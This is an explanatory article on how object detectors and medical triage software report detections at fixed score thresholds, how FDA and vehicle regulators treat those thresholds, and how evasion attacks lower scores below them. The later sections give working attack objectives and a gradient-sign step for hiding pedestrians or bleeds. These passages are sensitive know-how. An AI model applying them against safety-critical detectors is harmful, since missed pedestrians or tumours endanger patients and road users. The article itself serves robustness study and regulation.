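# Detector performance claims at fixed thresholds under adversarial attack

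## Detector scores, thresholds and evasion attacks

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of objects in it. Each entry has a position and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Car makers use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles in camera images, and medical software companies use them to mark possible tumours on scans. A finished product reports only the entries whose score reaches a fixed cut-off, called the operating threshold.

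A manufacturer's published statement that its product finds 94% of tumours is a performance claim. The figure applies at the score threshold used in the manufacturer's test, on images like those tested. An attacker who can push scores below the threshold may make a detector miss a tumour or a pedestrian even though the network still places a box in the right spot. There is no agreed answer to how well the 94% figure holds under such an attack.

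### From image to reported detection

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes how the detectors that were standard at the time process an image. The first layers turn the pixels into grids of numbers that represent edges, textures and larger patterns. The detector then proposes many rectangles that might contain an object. In a two-stage detector, a small extra network ranks these by objectness, an estimate of whether the rectangle contains anything, and keeps the best. For a 640 by 480 image, the two-stage Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000. A one-stage detector has no such filter and treats every rectangle on its grid as a proposal, which gives the one-stage RetinaNet 163,206 proposals.

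Next the network adjusts the edges of each rectangle and computes a score for each class of object, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". Some detectors in the YOLO family, which is common in industry, multiply the class score by the objectness. Each box, with its class and confidence score, is a candidate detection.

A detector usually outputs several overlapping boxes for one pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, with 0.5 a typical limit. Researchers use the same measure, typically at the same value, to judge whether a box matches a real object.

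Newer designs skip this step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, train their network to output one box per object directly, though they note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on suppression. Detectors without suppression evaluate a fixed number of slots whatever the scene contains. *TrackFlood* (2026), a study of attacks that slow down tracking software, reports 8,400 grid positions for a 640 by 640 image in one design and 300 slots in another.

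The last step is to discard detections that score below a threshold, which is 0.25 by default in Ultralytics' YOLO software, according to its *Configuration* page. Many systems instead apply the threshold before they remove duplicates, the order that *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for vehicle detectors, describes. The order doesn't change the result, because a low-scoring box never suppresses a higher-scoring one.

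Some medical products return a single score for the presence of disease in a whole case, such as one chest X-ray, without drawing boxes. The product compares that score with its threshold to decide whether to flag the case. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), which gives recommendations from a consortium of 73 experts on how to test medical image software, treats this as a separate problem from object detection, with separate measures.

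### Counting misses and false alarms

The measures are simplest when each case gets one score. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through a classifier, and 100 of the patients have the disease. The classifier flags 94 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 94%. Vehicle researchers call this recall. The classifier also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients and leaves 810 unflagged, so its specificity is 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 94 of 184, or about 51%. An operating point is a threshold together with the sensitivity and specificity it yields. Plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged, at every threshold, gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, on which each operating point is one dot.

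Specificity is harder to measure for detectors that draw boxes, because it requires a count of true negatives, and nobody can count the places in a photograph where a detector rightly drew no box. *Metrics reloaded* therefore rules out specificity and the area under the ROC curve for object detection. The usual substitute is the average number of false positives per image. Plotting sensitivity against that number gives the free-response ROC (FROC) curve (*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, 2021). *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) still draws an ROC curve for a person detector. It divides the detector's false positives by the number of wrong candidates output at a score of 0.001 or more, so the resulting rate depends on that minimum score.

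The table below shows ten candidates from an invented test of five street images, which contain five pedestrians in total. Each row gives the results when the threshold equals that row's score, so the system reports that candidate and all those above it.

| Score | What the box covers | Recall | Precision | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Pedestrian A | 20% | 100% | 0 |
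| 0.91 | Pedestrian B | 40% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.84 | Pedestrian C | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.72 | Signpost | 60% | 75% | 0.2 |
| 0.63 | Pedestrian D | 80% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.48 | Shadow | 80% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 0.37 | Pedestrian E | 100% | 71% | 0.4 |
| 0.29 | Litter bin | 100% | 63% | 0.6 |
| 0.18 | Poster | 100% | 56% | 0.8 |
| 0.07 | Tree | 100% | 50% | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the system raises no false alarms but misses two of the five pedestrians. At 0.5, it misses one and reports a signpost as a pedestrian. At 0.25, it finds all five but raises three false alarms in five images. The network and its scores are the same in each case. The manufacturer cannot simply pick the lowest threshold, because a car that brakes for every signpost is unusable. Its recall figure therefore has to be read together with the threshold it chose.

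Average precision (AP) summarizes the whole table in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve as the threshold falls from high to low. Here each newly found pedestrian adds a fifth of the precision at that row, for a total of about 0.90. AP depends on how the candidates rank, not on any particular threshold, so an attack that lowers scores without reordering them can leave it unchanged. *Metrics reloaded* objects to judging a detector by a single, possibly badly chosen cut-off, and recommends adding AP or an FROC score. That is good advice for comparing models, but a product in use applies a single cut-off to each patient's score.

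A detector's recall at a fixed threshold can also change from one set of images to another. Becker and colleagues ran the same small detector on clean photographs and on copies degraded by non-adversarial corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated weather. The threshold with the best balance of precision and recall was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on pixelated ones.

### Evasion attacks

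An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input or the scene, made at the time of use, that produces a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "object vanishing" for attacks meant to stop a detector from reporting an object that is present. This is the type of evasion attack that matters for missed tumours and pedestrians.

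Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack they know everything, including its internal weights. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption, but defends studying it because it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack they have little or no knowledge of the model, and often can only submit images and see the output. If the output includes confidence scores, they can estimate which changes lower them. If it includes only the final decision, the search is harder but still feasible, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers may also avoid most of the queries by building a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge, and using the result against the real target, since different models often share weaknesses. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks in how much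 the attacker knows.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. A digital attack alters the pixels before they reach the model, so the attacker needs some access to the path between the camera or scanner and the software. A physical attack alters the scene, for example with stickers on a road sign, a printed patch on a shirt or, against thermal cameras, a cut-out of heat-blocking material. A physical change has to survive new angles, distances and lighting, so designers optimise it over many random variations of the scene. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, for instance, rotate their patches by up to 20 degrees and vary the brightness by up to 10%, then paste them into existing photographs by computer. "Physical" in their study describes the threat, and they printed no patches. Whether the physical change was actually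 made is worth checking before treating any result of this kind as a field test.

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image. Without it, the attacker could paint the whole image black. For a digital attack, the budget is commonly the largest permitted change to any one pixel, set small enough that a person would not notice. For a patch attack, it is the patch's size, and the attacker may put anything within the patch. Liang and colleagues use a square patch with sides half as long as the shorter side of the box around the person, which leaves the head and limbs visible.

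The simplest digital attack takes a single step. Let $x$ be the image, $s(x)$ the confidence score of the candidate on the pedestrian, and $\epsilon$ the budget per pixel. The attacker computes the gradient of the score, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose, and then moves every pixel the other way:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x s(x)\right)$$

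The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size. The attacker darkens a pixel by $\epsilon$ if brightening it would raise the score, and brightens it by $\epsilon$ if that would lower the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a plus sign, because they were increasing a model's error. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the minus form for decreasing a quantity.

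Goodfellow and colleagues use a purely linear model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why invisible changes can have a large effect. If there are $n$ inputs with an average weight of size $m$, an attack that changes each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the sum will lower it by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, even though the change to each input stays tiny. A 640 by 640 colour image has about 1.2 million values, so with an average weight of 0.001 (an invented figure) and a change of one brightness level in 255, the sum falls by 4.8. Under the usual conversion of such a sum into a score between 0 and 1, that is enough to take 0.95 down to 0.13. Random noise of the same size barely changes the sum, because its positive and negative effects cancel. Coping with grainy images is therefore much easier for a detector than withstanding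 an attack.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so attackers usually take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change within the budget. They also have to deal with the many boxes proposed around each object, because if they lower only the best box's score, the next best takes its place. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which designs the heat-blocking cut-outs, lowers the scores of all the proposed boxes on the target at once, before duplicate removal.

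In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and the threshold and designs the attack around them. Knowing the threshold reduces the work, because the attacker can stop once the score falls just below it, for example at 0.49 against a product that flags inputs at 0.5. The relevant measure for the manufacturer's claim is then recall under attack, which is recall at the unchanged threshold after a stated attack within a stated budget has altered the inputs.

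### Low scores and vanished candidates

In the table, pedestrian D's box scores 0.63. If an attacker lowers that score to 0.49 and changes nothing else, recall at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 80% to 60%, even though the box is still in the right place and has the same rank. This is a score-lowering attack. In a removal attack, no correctly placed candidate for D remains at any usable score, so moving the threshold cannot bring D back. This distinction does not arise for a medical classifier with one score per case, because there is no box to remove and the attacker can change only the score.

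A detector can miss an object because it proposed no box there or because it scored a well-placed box below the cut-off, and its final output doesn't show which happened. Miller and colleagues examined the internals of two detectors to distinguish these cases in ordinary misses, with no attacker. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 29% of objects and RetinaNet missed 33% at a cut-off of 0.3. In 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, the detector had a well-placed box whose scores all fell below the cut-off. It had proposed no box on the object in only 20% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 6% of RetinaNet's. Well-placed boxes with low scores were therefore common in these tests, though both detectors are now old and natural misses may not resemble those an attacker causes.

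The best evidence on attacks comes from Yong and colleagues, who argue that earlier infrared attacks owed their success to lenient scoring. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 could cut an attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. They count this as a weakness of the attacks, and it is one for anyone who wants to hide from every possible detector. But such an attack can still hide a person from a product that only reports detections scoring 0.7 or higher.

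Many studies do not record which kind of miss an attack caused. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors on roadside cameras, counts a wrong class, a score of 0.5 or less, and a badly placed box as the same failure. Liang and colleagues separate "no box" from a box in the wrong place, but they judge "no box" at the threshold, so a pedestrian scored at 0.49 and a pedestrian with no meaningful candidate box are counted the same way. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial images, is more helpful because it reports the average confidence on real objects alongside AP.

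The line between the two is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. A detector with 8,400 fixed slots computes a score for every part of the image, and a slot over the pedestrian may well hold a score of 0.002 after the attack. Whether that counts as a surviving candidate depends on how many false alarms the system could tolerate at a threshold that low. A candidate scored 0.4 is probably recoverable, but one scored 0.002 probably isn't.

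There are four competing views on how evasion attacks affect a detector's performance claim. The first is that the claim does not cover attacks, because it described only ordinary use. The second is that a safety claim must be measured under attack before anyone relies on it. The third is that the rest of the system, such as tracking across frames, other sensors or the radiologist reading the scan, will compensate for the detector's lost performance. The fourth is that the claim should be restated as a minimum recall guaranteed against every change to the input within a stated budget.

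## Where approval fixes a threshold, in medical imaging and in vehicles

Approval fixes a detector's operating threshold in US medical imaging, though a single clearance can cover several thresholds. The manufacturer chooses the threshold, tests the product at that setting and reports the result in a document that the regulator reviews and publishes. Vehicle regulators test whether a car brakes in time for a dummy, and they leave the score threshold inside the software to the manufacturer.

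### How triage software reaches the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need. By law, a type of device that was not on sale before May 28, 1976 starts in class III, the strictest, whatever its risk, so its manufacturer needs premarket approval. Imaging software usually takes a shorter route, called 510(k) clearance after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that FDA cleared this way in 2025.

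For a 510(k), the manufacturer compares its product with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. FDA clears the product if it has the same intended use, is as safe and effective as the predicate, and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer has to match an existing product, and no general rule requires the product to detect a set percentage of cases, such as 90% or 95%.

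The first device of its kind has no predicate, so its manufacturer asks FDA to create a new category through De Novo classification. Viz.ai did this in September 2017 for ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to urgent scans. FDA agreed in February 2018, and its *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the category to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080. Later triage products can use ContaCT, or one another, as a predicate.

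The regulation defines triage software as software that analyses a scan and notifies clinicians that the scan may be urgent. The software may not take a case out of the reading queue, and radiologists still read every scan as they would without it. It also may not point to a location in the image, so it gives one score per case and draws no boxes.

Products in this category must meet FDA's special controls, which cover testing and labelling. The manufacturer has to write its test protocol in advance, run standalone tests of the software, and include enough cases from important subgroups to give a separate estimate, with a confidence interval, for each. The label has to describe the intended patients, the compatible scanners, the test results, and the situations in which the software may perform worse than expected, such as poor image quality. FDA lists five risks for this type of device,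 including delayed treatment when the software fails to prioritize a scan with a positive finding. It relies on testing and labelling to address all five.

The special controls require the manufacturer to measure performance properly and disclose it, and FDA's reviewers then judge whether the result is good enough. The controls contain no minimum sensitivity and no rule for choosing a threshold.

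### A clearance with seventeen operating points

Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, a program from the Sydney company Annalise-AI, checks CT scans of the brain for fresh bleeding. The FDA cleared it on April 3, 2023, under file number K223240, and published the company's summary of the evidence with the clearance letter (FDA, 2023). The predicate was InferRead CT Stroke.AI, a triage product from Infervision with a different algorithm and a different set of findings.

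The program is a convolutional neural network trained on more than 200,000 brain CT studies that radiologists had labelled. It checks for four kinds of bleeding: between the skull and the brain's outer membranes (subdural or epidural haematoma), in the fluid-filled space around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), in the brain tissue itself (intra-axial), and in the fluid chambers inside the brain (intraventricular). When it detects one, it notifies the hospital's imaging system so that the scan can move up the worklist, but it never moves a scan down.

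Annalise tested the program on scans newly acquired from five US hospital network sites and not used in development. There were 1,485 cases with slices up to 1.5 mm thick (1,003 positive) and 1,878 with slices between 1.5 and 5 mm (1,257 positive). The company assessed them as four separate cohorts, apparently one for each kind of bleeding. Mean ages were between 66 and 68, and about four in five patients were white. The scanners in the main study came from GE, Siemens and Toshiba.

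At least two board-certified neuroradiologists annotated each scan for bleeding, and a third settled disagreements. Their verdict is the reference standard, so a sensitivity of 94% means that the detector flagged 94% of the scans the panel called positive. This can differ from the share of all bleeds it finds, because the panel can miss faint ones too.

The table gives the results for subarachnoid haemorrhage on thin slices. The summary contains only percentages, so the scan counts are inferred from them. Every percentage and interval endpoint corresponds to a whole number of scans if the cohort had 147 positive and 85 negative cases.

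| Operating threshold | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Bleeds missed, of 147 | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | False alarms, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014372 | 98.0% (95.2–100.0) | 3 | 89.4% (82.4–95.3) | 9 |
| 0.060162 | 93.9% (89.8–97.3) | 9 | 96.5% (91.8–100.0) | 3 |
| 0.082652 | 89.8% (85.0–94.6) | 15 | 100% (100.0–100.0) | 0 |

Annalise could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 98%, 94% or 90% for the same network on the same scans, depending on the threshold. The network's scores rank the scans, and the company chose three thresholds, all below 0.1. A score of 0.08 therefore does not mean that the scan has an 8% chance of showing a bleed, or that it would go unflagged. Twelve of the 147 bleeds scored between the lowest and highest thresholds, which are less than 0.07 apart.

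The confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved the results given the number of scans, are fairly wide. At the middle threshold, the data are compatible with a true sensitivity of about 90% to 97%. The interval for the specificity of 100% has zero width, which is misleading. A method that estimates uncertainty by redrawing cases from the test set always gives zero width when the set contains no false alarms, because it has none to redraw. By the standard exact formula for proportions, 85 correct results out of 85 are compatible with a true specificity as low as about 96%.

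More than two-thirds of the thin-slice test scans were positive, a far higher share than a hospital would see in routine work. This hides how many of the program's alerts would be wrong in routine use, though it does not by itself distort sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients and 50 of them have a subarachnoid haemorrhage (an invented figure). At the lowest threshold, the program would flag 49 of the 50, along with about 100 of the other 950, so only about a third of its alerts would be right. At the middle threshold, it would flag 47 and raise about 34 false alarms. A hospital whose radiologists are already tired of alerts has a good reason to prefer the middle threshold, although it would leave two more bleeds in the ordinary queue.

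Across the four kinds of bleeding and two ranges of slice thickness, the summary lists 17 operating points. Four finding-and-threshold pairs appear for both thin and thick slices:

| Finding | Threshold | Thin slices: sensitivity / specificity | Thick slices: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural or epidural haematoma | 0.060177 | 91.4% / 86.7% | 82.4% / 89.6% |
| Intra-axial haemorrhage | 0.322700 | 93.1% / 85.6% | 90.3% / 90.3% |
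| Intraventricular haemorrhage | 0.015487 | 95.9% / 90.9% | 92.3% / 89.2% |
| Intraventricular haemorrhage | 0.051859 | 90.4% / 97.4% | 87.9% / 97.8% |

Sensitivity is lower on thick slices in every row. For subdural and epidural haematoma, the loss is nine percentage points, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. A routine difference in how the hospital prepares the scan changed recall at a fixed threshold without any attack on the images, so the summary gives separate figures for each slice range. For two of the findings, the company also added a lower threshold, reported only for thick slices, which recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

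FDA also received evidence on speed, since triage is useful only if the alert arrives early. In an internal bench test on 277 positive cases, the program took 81.6 seconds on average to process a scan and send its alert. FDA did not require Annalise to show that patients fared better.

The performance claim in K223240 is specific to a stated finding, a range of slice thickness, adults aged 22 or over, a panel's verdict as the truth, and a threshold given to six decimal places. The summary does not specify who chooses among the listed thresholds in a given hospital, or which one applies by default. The radiologist may not know this. According to FDA's database entry for this product type, the software passes on no information from its analysis beyond the triage alert, so a scan that scored just under the threshold looks the same on the worklist as one that scored zero.

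Publication also has a cost. Anyone who obtains the program's raw scores can read in a public document how far they need to fall.

### What FDA asks manufacturers to report

The regulation for triage software leaves much unspecified, and FDA's more detailed advice on thresholds covers a related product, computer-assisted detection software (CADe), which marks suspicious places in an image while the radiologist reads it. FDA's September 2022 guidance, which updates a 2012 document, covers CADe for colon CT, lung CT and chest X-rays. It expressly excludes triage software under 892.2080 and, like all FDA guidance, makes non-binding recommendations. It still shows what the agency's reviewers regard as a well-documented threshold.

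FDA asks for the sensitivity and the false positive rate at every operating point of the device, each with a confidence interval. If clinicians can choose or adjust the operating point, the manufacturer should report performance at each available setting, or over the whole range if the control is continuous. FDA also asks for the free-response ROC curve, which shows how the device would have performed at a slightly different threshold.

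A CADe product has a further cut-off that triage software lacks. It marks locations, so the manufacturer must decide how closely a mark has to match the real lesion to count as a hit. One company might require the centre of the mark to fall inside the lesion, and another might require the two areas to overlap by half. The reported sensitivity depends on this matching rule as well as on the confidence threshold, so FDA asks manufacturers to fix the rule before the test begins and to show how the results would change under stricter or looser versions.

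FDA calls the core test a standalone performance assessment, which tests the software by itself with no clinician involved. The test images should be independent of the training images and kept from the developers. FDA discourages repeated use of one test set because a company that tests version after version on the same scans will end up tuning its product to them, even unintentionally. A manufacturer that does reuse test data should limit how often any case appears, log who has had access, and report results separately for old and new cases. Thresholds are especially vulnerable to this problem because anyone who has seen the scores on a test set can move the cut-off to just below the scores of a few missed positives, which raises the published sensitivity without improving the network.

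FDA allows manufacturers to add difficult cases to the test set, which it calls stress testing. The cases must be hard for clinicians and fall within the intended use. A manufacturer should not select cases according to how its own device performs on them. This rule is sensible for ordinary testing, since hand-picked successes or failures would bias the estimate, but it excludes adversarial images, which are altered for their effect on the device. A manufacturer that wanted to measure recall under attack would have to test that separately.

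User-adjustable thresholds get more attention in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from January of that year that applies to AI-enabled devices of every kind, triage software included. FDA asks manufacturers to describe every element that a user can configure, and gives alert thresholds as an example. The description should explain:

- who may change the setting, and what training that person needs
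- how users can tell which setting is active
- whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network
- which pre-defined operating points the device offers, with their outputs and performance ranges
- how the manufacturer chose those points in view of the device's intended use
- how the setting could affect users' decisions.

The K223240 summary covers performance at each operating point well but omits the other items on this list, though the company may well have given FDA details that the public summary leaves out. The most valuable item on the list is probably the request for a reason behind each operating point. A hospital that knew why Annalise offers 0.014372 and 0.060162 could choose between them with more confidence than it can from two pairs of percentages.

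No final version of the draft guidance had appeared by early December 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, the second tier of guidances, which the agency publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA moved it up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027 on October 1, 2026, and aims to finalize it within twelve months.

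### Changing a threshold after clearance

A threshold that worked well in 2023 may produce too many false alarms or too many misses by 2026, because hospitals change scanners and patient populations shift. The manufacturer then has to work out whether it can change the threshold without a new 510(k). US regulations require one for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For CADe software, FDA's 2022 guidance gives the examples of changes to image processing, features, classification algorithms, training methods, training data or algorithm parameters. The list does not include the operating threshold, but the same document describes training as the procedure that establishes a product's parameters and thresholds. The threshold also directly determines how many patients the software misses, so a substantial change to it seems likely to require a new 510(k).

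If Annalise lets hospitals choose between thresholds of 0.014372 and 0.060162, a hospital that switches between them is still using the device as cleared, and both settings have published figures. A threshold of 0.005 would be new. Sensitivity on the existing test scans could not fall, since a lower threshold only adds alerts, but specificity could be anything below 89.4%, and FDA has seen no evidence on whether the device would still be useful for triage at that setting.

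For a new submission of CADe software, FDA may accept a standalone comparison of the old and new versions on the same data instead of a new study with radiologists if, for example, sensitivity has risen and the false positive rate has not increased. A better network can meet that condition, but lowering the threshold alone seldom will, because it nearly always adds false marks along with true ones.

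A predetermined change control plan, or PCCP, describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device later, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a further submission, as long as it follows the plan. The final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices is dated August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review.

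A threshold suits this arrangement well because it is a single number with easily measured effects. A hypothetical plan might allow any threshold between 0.01 and 0.09, provided sensitivity on at least 300 fresh positive scans stays above 92% and specificity above 88%. If a hospital's new scanners lowered the scores, the manufacturer could adjust the threshold within weeks. A plan without limits would have little value, since the published sensitivity would no longer describe the product in use. A plan written for scanner changes covers a response to an attack only if the manufacturer foresaw that use and described a test for it.

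A petition on behalf of the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have assessed the risk themselves and written their own monitoring plans. The petition was submitted on October 22, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. FDA refused on April 1, 2026, and recommended predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) instead.

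Carey reports that FDA rejected the petition's argument that radiologists would readily notice any change that affected safety because they look at the images themselves. FDA's reason was that an individual patient's true state of disease may not be known until after the software's output has contributed to a misdiagnosis. This is surely right for small shifts in a threshold. Moving the subarachnoid threshold from the lowest published value to the highest would make the program miss about 8 more bleeds in every 100, and a radiologist who sees a few such patients a month could not tell that from chance. FDA also noted that it had put every 510(k) under one of the relevant product codes on hold at some point over several years, each time for reasons that included flaws in the performance testing or its results. Many of those manufacturers had obtained clearances before. The figures in a published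 summary have at least been through that review.

### Vehicles: approval tests the car

In Europe, Japan and other countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a technical service tests each vehicle type and an authority approves it before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later buy a car and check it. Both systems assess how the complete vehicle behaves.

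UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. On a test track, the vehicle drives towards a soft pedestrian dummy that crosses its path at 5 km/h, and towards a dummy car that is stationary or moving slowly. For each approach speed up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets the highest speed at which the vehicle may hit the dummy. At the lower approach speeds this limit is zero, so the vehicle has to stop. The technical service runs each scenario twice and may add a third run if one fails. In the pedestrian category, no more than 10% of all runs may fail.

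That last figure does not require the detector to have 90% recall on individual frames, because a camera delivers dozens of frames per second and the car needs only enough detections to start braking in time. Suppose a detector reports the pedestrian in 60% of frames, and the braking software requires three reports within ten frames. If the misses were independent, ten frames would contain at least three reports about 99% of the time. Real misses cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be lower. A detector with excellent recall on a collection of photographs can also fail on the track if it first recognizes the dummy half a second too late.

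UN Regulation No. 157 comes closest to testing detection itself. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while the driver attends to something else. The manufacturer declares how far ahead the vehicle can detect other road users, which must be at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h, and the technical service verifies that distance on a track. The declared range applies to the whole sensing system, which may combine cameras with radar or lidar. Assessors also examine the manufacturer's safety documentation, which might include a confidence threshold, but the regulation does not prescribe a value for one.

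The US counterpart for emergency braking is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024. New cars and light trucks must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, which NHTSA tests in daylight and in the dark. As issued, the rule gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers a year longer.

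The US standard also includes two tests for false alarms. The car must not brake sharply for a steel plate on the road, or when it passes between two parked cars. A manufacturer that set its threshold very low to detect every pedestrian would risk failing these tests. But they limit the threshold only loosely, since a car can pass both and still brake for signposts and shadows elsewhere.

Euro NCAP awards cars their safety stars. It is not a regulator, but manufacturers take its ratings seriously. Its tests are more varied than the legal ones and include one that simulates a child running out from behind parked cars. A car earns points according to how well it avoids or softens the collision. A manufacturer could retrain its detector, halve the threshold and add a radar without changing the score, as long as the car brakes equally well.

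The document most concerned with the neural network itself is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It sets out a process in which the manufacturer starts from what the vehicle must do safely, derives requirements for the AI component, and assembles evidence that the component meets them. A company following it might well decide that its pedestrian detector needs a certain recall at a certain threshold. But compliance is voluntary, and the company chooses the numbers itself and normally doesn't publish its safety argument.

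A claim that a detector finds 94% of pedestrians has no official standing in the vehicle field. It may come from a research paper, a supplier's data sheet or an internal safety case, and its threshold may be a software default such as 0.25 or a research convention such as 0.5. The authorities have checked only that a particular car stopped, or slowed enough, in front of particular dummies on a clear track. An attack that cuts a detector's recall from 94% to 40% at a threshold of 0.5 does not contradict that finding, because the production car may use another threshold and other sensors. To find out whether the car would still pass under attack, someone would have to repeat the test with the attacker's patch on the dummy.

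## How an attack lowers a score and leaves the detection in place

To make a detector miss a pedestrian, an attacker uses a program that alters the image step by step to reduce a number called the objective. Most published objectives contain only confidence scores, not the box's position, so the box often stays on the pedestrian while its score falls.

### Objectives that lower scores

The simplest objective is a total. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) minimises the summed confidence of the objects the attacker wants to hide:

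$$\min_{\hat I}\ \sum_{y \in T} S(y \mid \hat I)$$

Here $\hat I$ is the altered video frame, $T$ is the set of target objects, and $S(y \mid \hat I)$ is the detector's confidence in object $y$. The frame must stay close to the original outside the attacked regions. The formula has no threshold, so a smaller total does not always mean more misses. Suppose two pedestrians each score 0.9 and the product's threshold is 0.5. Lowering one score to 0.05 hides one pedestrian and gives a total of 0.95. Lowering both scores to 0.49 hides both pedestrians but gives a total of 0.98, which is worse by this objective.

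Liang and colleagues minimise the highest person score among all the proposals, $\max_k z_k$. Each of their test images contains exactly one person, so once the highest score is below the threshold, the detector reports nobody. However, each step acts on only one box, so the search has to deal with overlapping boxes one at a time.

Yong and colleagues, whose attack lowers all the proposals on the target at once, use a logarithm:

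$$L = -\sum_i \log(1 - s_i)$$

With the logarithm, the most confident boxes get the largest gradients. A detector usually adds up evidence into a raw sum, then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with a function that flattens out at both ends. At a score of 0.99, a small change in the raw sum barely moves the score, so an attacker who minimises the score itself gets a weak gradient. The gradient with respect to the raw sum is $s(1-s)$ for the plain score and $s$ for the logarithmic version, which makes the second a hundred times larger at 0.99.

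An attacker can target both objectness and class probability in detectors that compute them separately. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, alter images on their way from a USB camera to the detector. Their objective multiplies the two scores for each candidate box and adds up the products. Minimising the total removes boxes, and maximising it fills the image with false ones. They also try a version that divides the total by a measure of the boxes' sizes. An attacker can lower that ratio by enlarging the boxes as well as by lowering the scores, so the boxes may stop fitting the objects.

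The most direct way to get an empty result is the "vanishing" version of the attack in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, by Yahn, Tekin and colleagues. It changes the image until the detector's output, both boxes and classes, matches an empty list of objects as closely as possible. On the AlignDETR detector, this cut mean average precision (AP averaged over the object classes) from 51.4 to 1.6, while the general version of the attack left it at 18.1.

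### Stopping at the threshold

All these objectives reward the attacker for pushing scores as low as possible. An attacker who knows the threshold can turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that gets the score below it. In simplified form, this is the objective of Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*:

$$\min_{I'}\ \lVert I' - I \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(I') \le t$$

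The attack now minimises the size of the change, with the score only as a condition. The program approximates this by taking small steps inside the detected boxes until the detector reports nothing. It can also stop earlier, at a chosen amount of distortion.

The linear model used earlier to explain the gradient step gives a rough idea of how much an attacker must change an image to reach different scores. In that model, changing every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 lowered the raw sum by 4.8. Lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.5 requires the raw sum to drop by 2.9, which takes about 0.6 of a brightness level. Reaching 0.25 takes about 0.8 of a level, and reaching 0.01 takes about 1.6. So an attacker who stops at 0.5 needs less than half the change required to reach 0.01. Real images store whole brightness levels and real networks are not linear, but stopping at a higher score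 should still require a smaller change.

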